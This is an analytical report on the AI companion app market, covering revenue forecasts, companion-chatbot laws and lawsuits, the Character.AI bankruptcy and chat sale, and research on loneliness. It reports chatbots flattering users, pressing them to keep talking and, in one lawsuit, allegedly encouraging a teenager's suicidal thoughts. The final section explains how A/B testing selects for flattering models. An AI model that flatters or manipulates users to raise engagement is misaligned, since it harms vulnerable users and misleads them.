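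The two theses differ most on whether assistants and dedicated apps are substitutes. Quarterly revenue in companion apps rose more than twelvefold between early 2023 and early 2026, while ChatGPT became one of the most widely used products in the world. If the two were close substitutes, free chatbots should have held back spending on the apps. This is good evidence that an ordinary assistant doesn't replace character roleplay. It is weaker evidence about the future, because no assistant with ChatGPT's reach has yet offered free characters with adult content. Grok came closest with its character Ani, and spending on dedicated apps kept growing after Ani's launch, but Ani was at first available only to subscribers of a much smaller service.

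Sacra expects general character chat to move into the big platforms and independent companies to survive on fan communities, better roleplay and social features. The evidence so far fits this split better than either thesis alone. People already go mostly to assistants for emotional support and advice, while those who want a particular character still pay for a dedicated app. Neither side has given numbers, but each claim implies results that a forecaster could check by the end of 2029. The thresholds below start from this year's middle estimate of $1.3 billion for dedicated products, including web payments and advertising.

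| Measure | If assistants absorb companionship | If dedicated apps last as entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of dedicated products | Peaks by 2028, then falls below $1.3 billion | At least doubles, to $2.6 billion or more |
| New apps | Fewer launches, and few of them earn money | Launches continue, and several of the top ten are less than three years old |
| What users pay for | Mostly adult content that assistants refuse | Stories, pictures and licensed characters as well |
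| Effect of free characters in a major assistant | Dedicated apps lose paying users within a year | Little change in spending |

Muse may provide the first real test of absorption. As of late October, its reported users were all in the United States and Canada, while Zeta earns most of its money in South Korea and Japan. If Muse stays in North America through 2027 and companion apps there lose paying users while those in East Asia keep theirs, absorption would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to include web payments and Android, since Apple's tighter rules could reduce iPhone spending in one region more than the other.

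## Laws, lawsuits and age limits

Barring minors from every dedicated companion app would cost the industry about $80 million a year at 2026 spending, or 6% of its revenue. The evidence on users' ages is poor, so the figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $180 million. The loss could be larger if age checks also put off adults.

Laws and lawsuits affect several inputs to a forecast. An age limit shrinks the population that a company can sell to. Age checks, crisis protocols and lawsuits add costs that don't fall when people chat less. Rules about the product itself, such as a ban on characters that profess love to a child, could lower the share of users who pay and how much they spend. Most laws so far protect minors or require disclosure, so they hardly restrict what adults can buy.

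### What California and New York count as a companion

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the enacted text, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025 according to the legal news site Mondaq, has a narrower definition. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that is designed to simulate a sustained relationship, remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

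ChatGPT probably meets California's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a system can do. The state exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT could be exempt from New York's law, which excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also describes California's definition as slightly broader than New York's. Apps that sell interactive fiction can't easily use California's video game exemption, because it covers only bots that are limited to discussing the game and can't discuss mental health or sex.

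New York and California both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. In California, adults get such a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human.

These duties cost little to meet, and New York's penalties are modest. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or $5.5 million for a full year, which is about what Character.AI earned in its best month. The cost of violating California's law is harder to predict because anyone injured can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. At that rate, 10,000 successful claims over one violation each would cost at least $10 million.

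### California's law for children

In September 2026 Newsom signed a much stricter law for minors, SB 1119, called Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the name honours Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported the bill. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, which he feared would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

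The new law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off by default, and only a parent can change these settings. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

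Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- expressing romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive flattery
- discouraging breaks
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going

These rules exclude most of what a companion product usually offers. A story app could still entertain a 15-year-old, but a companion that can't remember last week's conversations or claim to care about the user is hard to sell.

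Many companies will find it easier to exclude children. An operator that admits only adults has to determine users' ages and publish its method. One that admits children also needs risk assessments, parental controls, a crisis protocol and, eventually, independent audits. An operator can skip age checks by treating everyone as a child, but a romance app that did so would have to give up its product.

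The age check itself may cost developers little. The law relies mainly on another California act, which has apps request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. The bracket depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so it will miss children whose parents enter the wrong age or lend them a phone.

A prosecutor can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If California had its proportional share of Character.AI's 2.1 million declared minors in the United States, that was about 240,000 accounts. A negligent violation affecting all of them could carry a penalty of up to $1.2 billion. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but even a violation affecting 1% of them could cost $12 million, more than two months of the company's revenue.

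California legislators softened SB 1119 before passing it. Successive versions of the bill show that they removed a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors and the right to seek punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026). They also postponed much of the bill. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including break reminders every three hours, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1, 2027. The deletion has no delayed start date, so California will apparently have fewer rules for child users in the first half of 2027 than it has now.

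### Congress, the FTC and the other states

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the strictest of the federal bills. It would bar minors from AI companions, require age verification for chatbot accounts, and create criminal fines for offering minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

Several bills from 2026 would let minors keep using AI companions but change what they can do. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes one that would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children. Another, the SAFE KIDS Act, would set up a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In a forecast, the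 GUARD Act would remove 13- to 17-year-olds from the user population, while these milder bills would mostly reduce how much each of them is worth to companies.

Neither approach is close to settled. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots, while several senators called a package that had already passed the House "toothless". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader AI bill that would override state AI laws. Federal law could therefore loosen the rules in California as well as tighten them elsewhere.

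The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. It included a plan for federal legislation to override state rules, but exempted laws that protect children from that plan.

Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect in January 2027, and a bill in the New York State Senate would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Most bills fail, so the count exaggerates the burden, but even a few incompatible laws are enough to make legal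 advice a large expense for a small developer.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from users' engagement. The recipients were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, which include more makers of general assistants and social networks than companion start-ups. The orders are part of a study and carry no fines for what a company's answers reveal, but the FTC can use the answers to decide whom to investigate.

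### Rules in other countries

Italy was the first country to act against a large companion app, even though it had no law on companion apps. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for processing the data without a valid legal basis and for lacking an adequate age check. The fine exceeded two months of Replika's revenue, as estimated by Sacra.

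The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for companions either. It bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. A regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the harm, so ordinary flattery or a clingy character probably wouldn't violate the ban. But the fines are much larger than Italy's, and a successful case could affect products for adults as well as children.

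Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content, including chatbots they have made. As passed in 2023, it did not cover some private one-to-one conversations with chatbots, and in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap. Australia addressed companion chatbots directly through industry codes that took effect in March 2026. Its online safety regulator had already demanded in October 2025 that Character.AI, Chai and two smaller companies explain how they protected children.

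China has the most specific rules for AI companions. Its measures on human-like interactive AI took effect in July 2026 and prohibit services that offer minors a virtual partner or relative. A draft from December 2025 also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. Human takeover requires staff at all hours, and its cost grows with the number of users in crisis.

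| Rule | What it covers | Main requirements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Crisis protocol; notice if users could mistake the bot for a human | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| California SB 1119 (most duties from July 2027) | The same chatbots | Age determination; limits on time, memory and emotional claims for children | $15,000 per child for an intentional violation |
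| New York's companion law | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with memory and unprompted emotional questions | Crisis protocol; notice every three hours | $15,000 a day |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | No minors; age verification | $100,000 fine |
| EU AI Act | All AI systems | No harmful manipulation; disclosure that the user is talking to AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
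| UK Online Safety Act | Services with shared content, search or pornography | Protection of children; age checks for pornography | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Australian industry codes | Includes AI companion chatbots | Age checks before sexual or self-harm content | A$49.5 million |
| China's interim measures | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Suspension of the service |

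### Lawsuits over deaths and harm

Families of teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves have brought multiple lawsuits against Character.AI, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024. His mother's complaint alleged that a character drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

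Much of the legal argument was about whether a chatbot is a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness, whereas the publisher of a book is rarely liable for what a reader does after reading it. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of an age check, rather than the ideas expressed in the chats. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

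The ruling affects costs even though it came early in the case, because a company can't rely on getting such a case dismissed before it has to hand over internal documents. That makes settling attractive. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Florida case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. As a result, no jury has decided whether Character.AI's design caused a death, and no appeals court has reviewed the product ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

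State governments have also sued. Kentucky's attorney general filed a case against Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states had negotiated with the company over child safety and privacy but hadn't reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

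### The sale of users' chats

Bankruptcy raised the new legal question of whether a companion company can sell its users' conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the auction of Character.AI's data, which includes chats with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. They say the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that each chat comes with the user's profile and internet address. The sale also includes the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

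The states cite that policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But Bot Mutiny notes that bankruptcy law's special protection for personal data applies only if a company promised not to transfer it. It argues that Character.AI's policy allowed transfers. Both readings may be correct, because a company can promise not to sell data on its own while reserving the right to transfer it when the whole business changes owners.

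Character.AI has since said that the accounts and data of under-18s won't go to the buyer. That protects only users the company has identified as minors. The states believe it probably recorded many children as adults, because it lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025. Their conditions for any buyer include age checks that don't rely only on a declared birthdate, a chance for everyone to delete their data before the sale, and a ban on training models on chats without valid consent.

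The $24.7 million cash price, which also covers the app itself, works out to about $1.18 for each of the 21 million accounts. If the court lets the buyer take only the chats of users who consent, companion companies will be worth less when they fail, and their lenders and investors will recover less. Users might trust the apps more, but there is no evidence yet that this affects which app they choose.

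### What happened when Character.AI excluded minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But the states told the bankruptcy court that minors could get around the restriction, that it didn't cover a feature called Stories, and that a new owner could reverse it at any time.

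Nobody has published a clean measurement of the effect on use, but we can compare the loss of about 8 million monthly users since early 2025 with the number of minors who might have left.

According to Bot Mutiny, about 10% of the 21.6 million American accounts that Character.AI had by March 2025 belonged to people who said they were minors. If minors were also 10% of monthly users, losing them all would explain a quarter of the decline of 8 million. Their true share was probably higher, because some children gave a false age. Most users were aged 13 to 25. If two-thirds were in that range and were spread evenly across those ages, minors made up about 25% of all users, enough to explain about 5 million of the loss. If all users were in that range, minors made up nearly 40%, enough to explain almost the whole decline.

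### Revenue at risk

The share of an app's revenue that comes from minors depends on how many there are and how much they bring in compared with adults:

**share of revenue at risk = m × r ÷ (m × r + 1 − m)**

Here *m* is minors' share of users and *r* is revenue per minor divided by revenue per adult. No large companion company publishes *r*. Teenagers have less money than adults and often no bank card, but they still see ads. If a quarter of Character.AI's users were minors, and they paid nothing but saw as many ads as adults, each would bring in about 40% as much revenue as an adult. Zeta and Crack capped teenagers' spending at $66 a month, which suggests that some teenagers also spend heavily.

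Dedicated products will probably earn $1.3 billion in 2026. About $100 million of this comes from romantic sites outside the app stores. Roughly half of the rest comes from romantic and adult apps, which are already supposed to exclude minors. Character.AI, which earns about $60 million a year, has also excluded them. That leaves about $550 million from other products.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
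| Minors' share of users | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Revenue per minor, relative to an adult | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of exposed revenue | 2.7% | 14% | 33% |
| Revenue at risk | $15 million | $80 million | $180 million |
| Share of the $1.3 billion market | 1% | 6% | 14% |

These figures assume that every country excludes minors and that every minor leaves. If half of them stayed by claiming to be adults, the middle loss would be $40 million. It would also be about $40 million if only the United States had a ban, since about half of revenue comes from that country. But romantic apps surely have some underage users, and if they had as many as the other apps, the middle estimate would double.

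Profit could fall less than revenue, or even rise, because losing users also cuts computing costs. Under the middle assumptions, each minor who left Character.AI saved the company about 33 cents a month, net of lost income. An app that earns as much per user as Zeta would probably lose profit when minors left. SB 1119's two-hour daily limit would also reduce computing costs.

Adults contribute far more to total revenue than minors. If age checks drove away adults who supplied a tenth of adult spending, dedicated products would lose about $120 million, 50% more than in the middle case for minors. Subscribers have already shared their card details, so they may not object to a quick age signal from their phone. They are more likely to object to providing a passport photo to an app where they have described their sexual fantasies. For adult products, the method of checking could therefore affect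 revenue more than the age limit does.

The effect on 2036 is harder to estimate. A 13-year-old excluded today will be 23 by then and free to subscribe, so an age limit directly removes only the users who are under 18 at the time. A decade of exclusion would also lower use among young adults if people form the habit in their teens, but hardly at all if they start when they first live alone.

### Smaller market, larger companies or a move underground

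The estimate only weakly supports the view that regulation will shrink the market. Even the high case removes only 14% of revenue, about as much as two months of growth would add at the pace Sensor Tower measured between January and August 2026. Companion companies face a greater risk from large damages awards and from rules that cover adults. A verdict that treats an affectionate character as a defective product for adult users would threaten what these companies sell, and age checks would not protect them from it.

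Large companies have some influence over the rules, which supports the view that regulation will entrench them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products. New York's exemption for productivity tools shows how this could work. If ChatGPT isn't legally a companion, OpenAI can offer many of the same conversations as Replika with fewer legal duties, while Replika has to comply in full.

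California has partly avoided this problem. Its definition probably includes general assistants, and companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue don't need SB 1119's audits until 2032. No company that mainly sells a companion app is known to earn that much. Because penalties apply per child, a company with a hundred million users also faces far more risk than a start-up with a hundred thousand. OpenAI may have supported the law to burden smaller rivals, but it also had good reason to want clear rules because it already faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

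The concern with the most evidence is that people will move to unregulated apps, though that evidence comes mainly from app stores. New iPhone users already have to use the web for PolyBuzz, Chai and Zeta. A teenager turned away by one app can find a website that requires only a click to confirm their age, or borrow an adult's account. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) makes a different objection in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, which is that such rules impose one way of raising children on every household.

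But a website outside the law can't easily advertise, and it depends for payment on card companies that have dropped adult businesses before. Strict rules are therefore likely to reduce measured revenue more than use, especially among teenagers, who bring in little money. The larger effect on competition may come in 2032, when California's audit exemption ends and smaller apps have to pay for audits for the first time. If the market supports several companies with $500 million in revenue by then, the audits will cost those companies little.

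## Effects on users and on social life

Talking to an AI companion makes many people feel less lonely for an evening or a week. Over a year, heavier use is associated with slightly lower wellbeing and less time spent with other people, although nobody has yet shown that the use causes either. These effects also affect demand, because they influence how long people keep using a companion, what they pay for it, and how strongly governments and other people object.

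### Relief over days and weeks

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on short-term relief from loneliness. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it also reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks. Feeling heard explained much of the relief.

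Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, describes a week-long experiment with a chatbot that had typing indicators, delayed replies and a memory of the last 40 messages. Daily chats reduced loneliness throughout the week, but the effect was temporary. People also got more relief than they had expected, so some people who tell pollsters they would never try a companion may be underestimating the benefit.

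The loneliest participants benefited most. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean, since people who feel unusually lonely one day tend to feel less lonely later whatever they do.

A conversation with a stranger is also a low standard for human company. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had people text daily with either an AI companion or a randomly assigned human peer, and the human reduced loneliness more. The human pairs had a slight advantage because they had first met briefly in person. Metko, who summarises the study for the newsletter BrainPost, concludes that AI may suit someone who needs an immediate lift in mood, while human relationships help more in the long term.

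Fortune (2026) reports that in the largest experiment, researchers in the CESifo economics network followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. People thought their chatbot conversations went better than a conversation with a human would have, but chatting may also have left them lonelier. This doesn't contradict De Freitas and colleagues, who measured how people felt around the time of a chat, since someone can enjoy each conversation and still feel lonelier after a month.

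### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

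None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and many early news stories led with this result. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so some participants could have chatted more because their month was going badly.

Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial, but they all had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether having one helps or harms. It is, however, good evidence that switching from text to voice, or from discussing practical topics such as recipes to discussing feelings, makes little difference over four weeks.

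Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Character.AI's users average at least 75 minutes, so the trial can't establish how use affects the people who provide most of the industry's traffic.

### Effects over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased this use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

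The evidence for the second half of this loop, in which chatbot use predicts greater isolation, is weaker. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

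Their study also helps show whether existing users are chatting more often, which the opinion polls left open. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially in any given wave, and that average frequency didn't change significantly over the year. If loneliness and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other, average frequency should have risen.

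For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first. The estimates imply that one standard deviation more use went with about 0.08 standard deviations less wellbeing, or roughly a tenth of a point on questions where answers typically vary by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

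It is still uncertain whether chatbot use affects wellbeing or the other way round, because this link comes from measuring both in the same survey. Chatbot use at the start of the year did not, by itself, predict wellbeing at the end. Losing a job during the year, for example, might have made someone feel worse, stay home and chat more.

Dropout could also bias the result. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey, so the follow-up probably contains too few contented heavy users. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it can't account for differences they didn't measure.

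Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead of surveys. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected a year of their posts from before and after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched them with similar Reddit users who discussed general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI, and compared how each group's language changed. The Replika group wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

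The before-and-after design rules out fixed differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been gloomier, but not a crisis that began just before someone joined. The study uses each person's first forum post as the starting date, rather than their first conversation with Replika, and people may write more openly about despair once they find a sympathetic community. Some of the grief may also have been about the product, since Luka angered many users by removing erotic roleplay in February 2023.

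Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users. People described Replika as a safe place to express themselves and rehearse social situations, and some also said they relied on it too much and withdrew from others.

### Which users do better or worse

Hours of use alone are a poor guide to harm. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and could explain about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use all helped explain it, but the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

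A small social network seems to be the most important warning sign. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions have lower wellbeing. The people who get the most relief from a single conversation may therefore also be the most at risk from depending on companions.

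A close bond with an AI isn't necessarily harmful. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as an object to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups, so feeling cared for by an AI apparently does little to relieve it. Bonded users didn't necessarily believe that the AI had a mind, and many also valued it as a practical tool.

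### What users report

Users are mostly positive about AI companions. In Elon University's survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they feel worse. Only 7% said it sometimes makes them feel lonely. But 35% said the AI agrees with them too much at times, 27% said it sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 15% said it can make them feel less in touch with reality.

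Among adult internet users who talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot if they no longer could, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% wouldn't miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6% of all adult internet users. That is close to the share who turn to AI when lonely, though these may not be the same people.

These answers can't show whether AI improved anyone's life. Users can't know how they would have felt if they had called a friend, gone for a walk or waited. People who felt worse may have quit, which would leave a happier group to answer the survey. The question also covered AI in general, and most companion users rely on it for research and practical advice too, so the 77% can include people who feel better only because AI helped them with practical tasks.

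Users also have trouble noticing slow changes. A nightly chat can improve someone's mood every time while the friends they no longer see gradually stop calling. The user would accurately report the better mood but might never connect the loss of contact with the app.

### Whether companions displace human contact

Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people in person only at the second survey. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time. In their estimates, under a third of the association between companion use and lower wellbeing runs through in-person time, although they conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains it. The remaining association was two to three times as large as the part running through in-person time, but it was not statistically significant.

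Lonely people may also have had less company before they started using the app. A stronger test would measure how much time people spend with others in person before they start using a companion app, and again at several points afterwards.

Another study, published in *Psychology & Marketing*, links emotionally intelligent companions to better mental health and weaker offline relationships in the same users. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports that both effects were stronger with augmented reality than with text. If that holds up, the more lifelike products that companies are building could strengthen both effects.

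### Testing the comparison with dating apps

Sensor Tower's figures are the most widely repeated evidence of displacement. According to DatingNews, a site about the dating industry, the time Americans spent on AI companion apps rose from 580 million hours in the first quarter of 2025 to about 705 million in the first quarter of 2026, while time on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million.

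Neither DatingNews nor Sensor Tower's press release defines a companion app. Sensor Tower reports on "AI Assistant" apps such as ChatGPT as a separate market, so the 705 million hours probably exclude them. The comparison is with a category broader than dating, because social discovery apps also help people find friends.

The total can be checked by asking how many users it requires:

| Average time per user | Hours per user in the quarter | American users needed |
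|---|---|---|
| 47 minutes a day (5.5 hours a week), the average in Sahandi and Banks's sample | 71 | 10 million |
| 75 minutes a day, an earlier figure for Character.AI | 113 | 6.3 million |
| 120 minutes a day, a later figure for Character.AI | 180 | 3.9 million |

These user numbers are believable. Pew's survey implies that about 8 million American adults use Character.ai at least occasionally, and other apps add more. DatingNews also reports Sensor Tower's finding that 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the previous three months, which is about 3.6 million people. The figure of 705 million hours is still somewhat high, since it requires typical users, not just enthusiasts, to chat for most of an hour a day.

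It is doubtful that worldwide time on companion apps more than doubled, as the same article claims. Sensor Tower's release reports such an increase for all generative AI apps, from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 to 36 billion in the first half of 2026. American time on companion apps grew by 22%.

Even if the hours are accurate, they don't show that people are giving up dating. People use dating apps to arrange dates that happen elsewhere, whereas conversation is the whole product of a companion app. Thirty million people spending six minutes a day on dating apps would account for nearly all of the 280 million hours. Companion apps gained 125 million hours over the year while dating apps lost 50 million, so at least 60% of the companion apps' gain came from something other than dating apps. Some of the dating apps' loss may also have nothing to do with AI.

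### Friendship, dating, marriage and births

The evidence on friendship and everyday contact is the strongest, but still mixed. In the Elon survey, 59% of companion users would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, 27% value both about equally and 11% prefer AI. Only 6% said their AI sometimes discourages them from talking with other people.

Some people use AI to practise talking with other people. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with a specialised chatbot, Noora, and carried the empathy skills into real life. Noora's designers built it for practice, so the result doesn't extend to an app that earns more when people keep using it.

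There is some evidence about attitudes to dating but almost none about dating behaviour. Many companion users already have a partner, including 59% of the Character.AI users in the first survey by Zhang and colleagues. Folk and Dunn found that people did not use social chatbots more after a breakup, which counts against the idea that people commonly turn to AI to replace a lost partner. No study has yet followed single people to see whether those who use AI companions go on fewer dates or take longer to find a partner.

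The effect of AI companions on marriage and births is only conjecture. About 1% of Americans told YouGov that they have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. If that were true of 1% of people of childbearing age, and none of them had children as a result, the country would have about 1% fewer births, or 36,000 a year. Births commonly change by that much from one year to the next, so researchers couldn't detect the effect in national statistics. The actual reduction would be far smaller, because many of these people have human partners or would not have had a child that year anyway. American birth rates had already been falling for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed.

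A larger effect by 2036 is possible, particularly if people who start using companions as teenagers put off relationships. A forecaster who assumes a larger effect should state that it is an assumption.

### Three feedbacks in a forecast

**Relief sustains use.** Lonely people turn to chatbots, get temporary relief and come back. If use also makes them lonelier, the loop reinforces itself. Suppose a one-unit rise in loneliness raises use by *a* units, and a one-unit rise in use raises loneliness by *b* units, with both measured in standard deviations. The loop then multiplies the original effect on use by:

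**amplification = 1 ÷ (1 − a × b)**

The loop adds 1% if *a* and *b* are both 0.1, and about 10% if both are 0.3. Zhang and colleagues found a link of about 0.08 between use and wellbeing, so a runaway spiral across the whole market is unlikely, though individuals could have much stronger loops.

Habit affects the forecast more. Of the 439 people in the follow-up survey, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots a year later. All of them had used Character.AI for more than a month when the study began, so the 75% excludes the many people who try a companion and quit within days. Those who had used it most intensively were more likely to continue, but those who mainly wanted companionship were not. If a quarter of established users left every year, only about 6% of today's would remain in 2036. Departures usually slow among long-term users, but most of the revenue in 2036 will still have to come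 from people who haven't started yet.

**Dependence may raise spending.** Zhang and colleagues show that heavy use persists, but they didn't measure payments, and no study has matched users' dependence scores with what they pay. Market-wide totals are only weak evidence. Worldwide companion revenue has more than doubled each year on average, while Americans' hours of use grew by 22%. If American revenue doubled too, spending per hour rose by about 64%, to roughly 11 cents. Growing attachment could explain the increase, but so could higher prices and new things to buy, such as the in-app purchases that Character.AI introduced in early 2026.

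Any such rise would mostly benefit companies that charge for each message or picture, rather than those that sell flat subscriptions.

**Visible harm brings stigma and regulation.** A death that leads to a lawsuit gets far more attention than thousands of users having a slightly better evening. Legislation is slow, though. California passed its first AI companion law about 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death.

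Stigma can discourage the use of AI companions even without legal restrictions. DatingNews reports a Match Group study of 1,000 people in which 47% had a negative view of AI in romance, and 51% of women aged 18 to 24 said they would not date someone who uses a companion app. Match owns dating apps, so it has an interest in this result, and people don't always act as they tell surveys they would. But if young men believe that using a companion will hurt their chances of dating, some will avoid companions and others will hide their use. Avoidance would lower revenue, while concealment would lower only reported use. If reported use fell but payments did not, that would suggest people were hiding their use.

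In a cautious forecast, relief from loneliness would raise retention slightly, and dependence would raise spending only in the high case. Harm to users is better modelled as occasional sharp losses, a year or two after a scandal, than as a steady reduction in growth.

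## Which AI traits the market rewards

When companies test AI companions on their users, models that are fairly warm and quick to agree tend to do best. Openly needy or possessive models do worse, because people who feel pressured say they would leave. Pricing also matters, because a user who talks all evening can make the company money or lose it money.

Commercial selection is the process by which traits that raise profit become more common in the AI systems on sale. For example, if a company keeps whichever version of its model scores best with users, and flattery raises the score, the product becomes more flattering even if nobody at the company intended it.

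### How a trait spreads

A full round of selection has five steps:

1. A company chooses a measure of success, such as the share of users who return after 30 days or the amount they spend.
2. It gives different versions of its model to randomly chosen groups of users, which is called an A/B test.
3. It releases the version with the best result to everyone.
4. It trains the next version on how users responded to this one.
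5. Rivals copy what worked.

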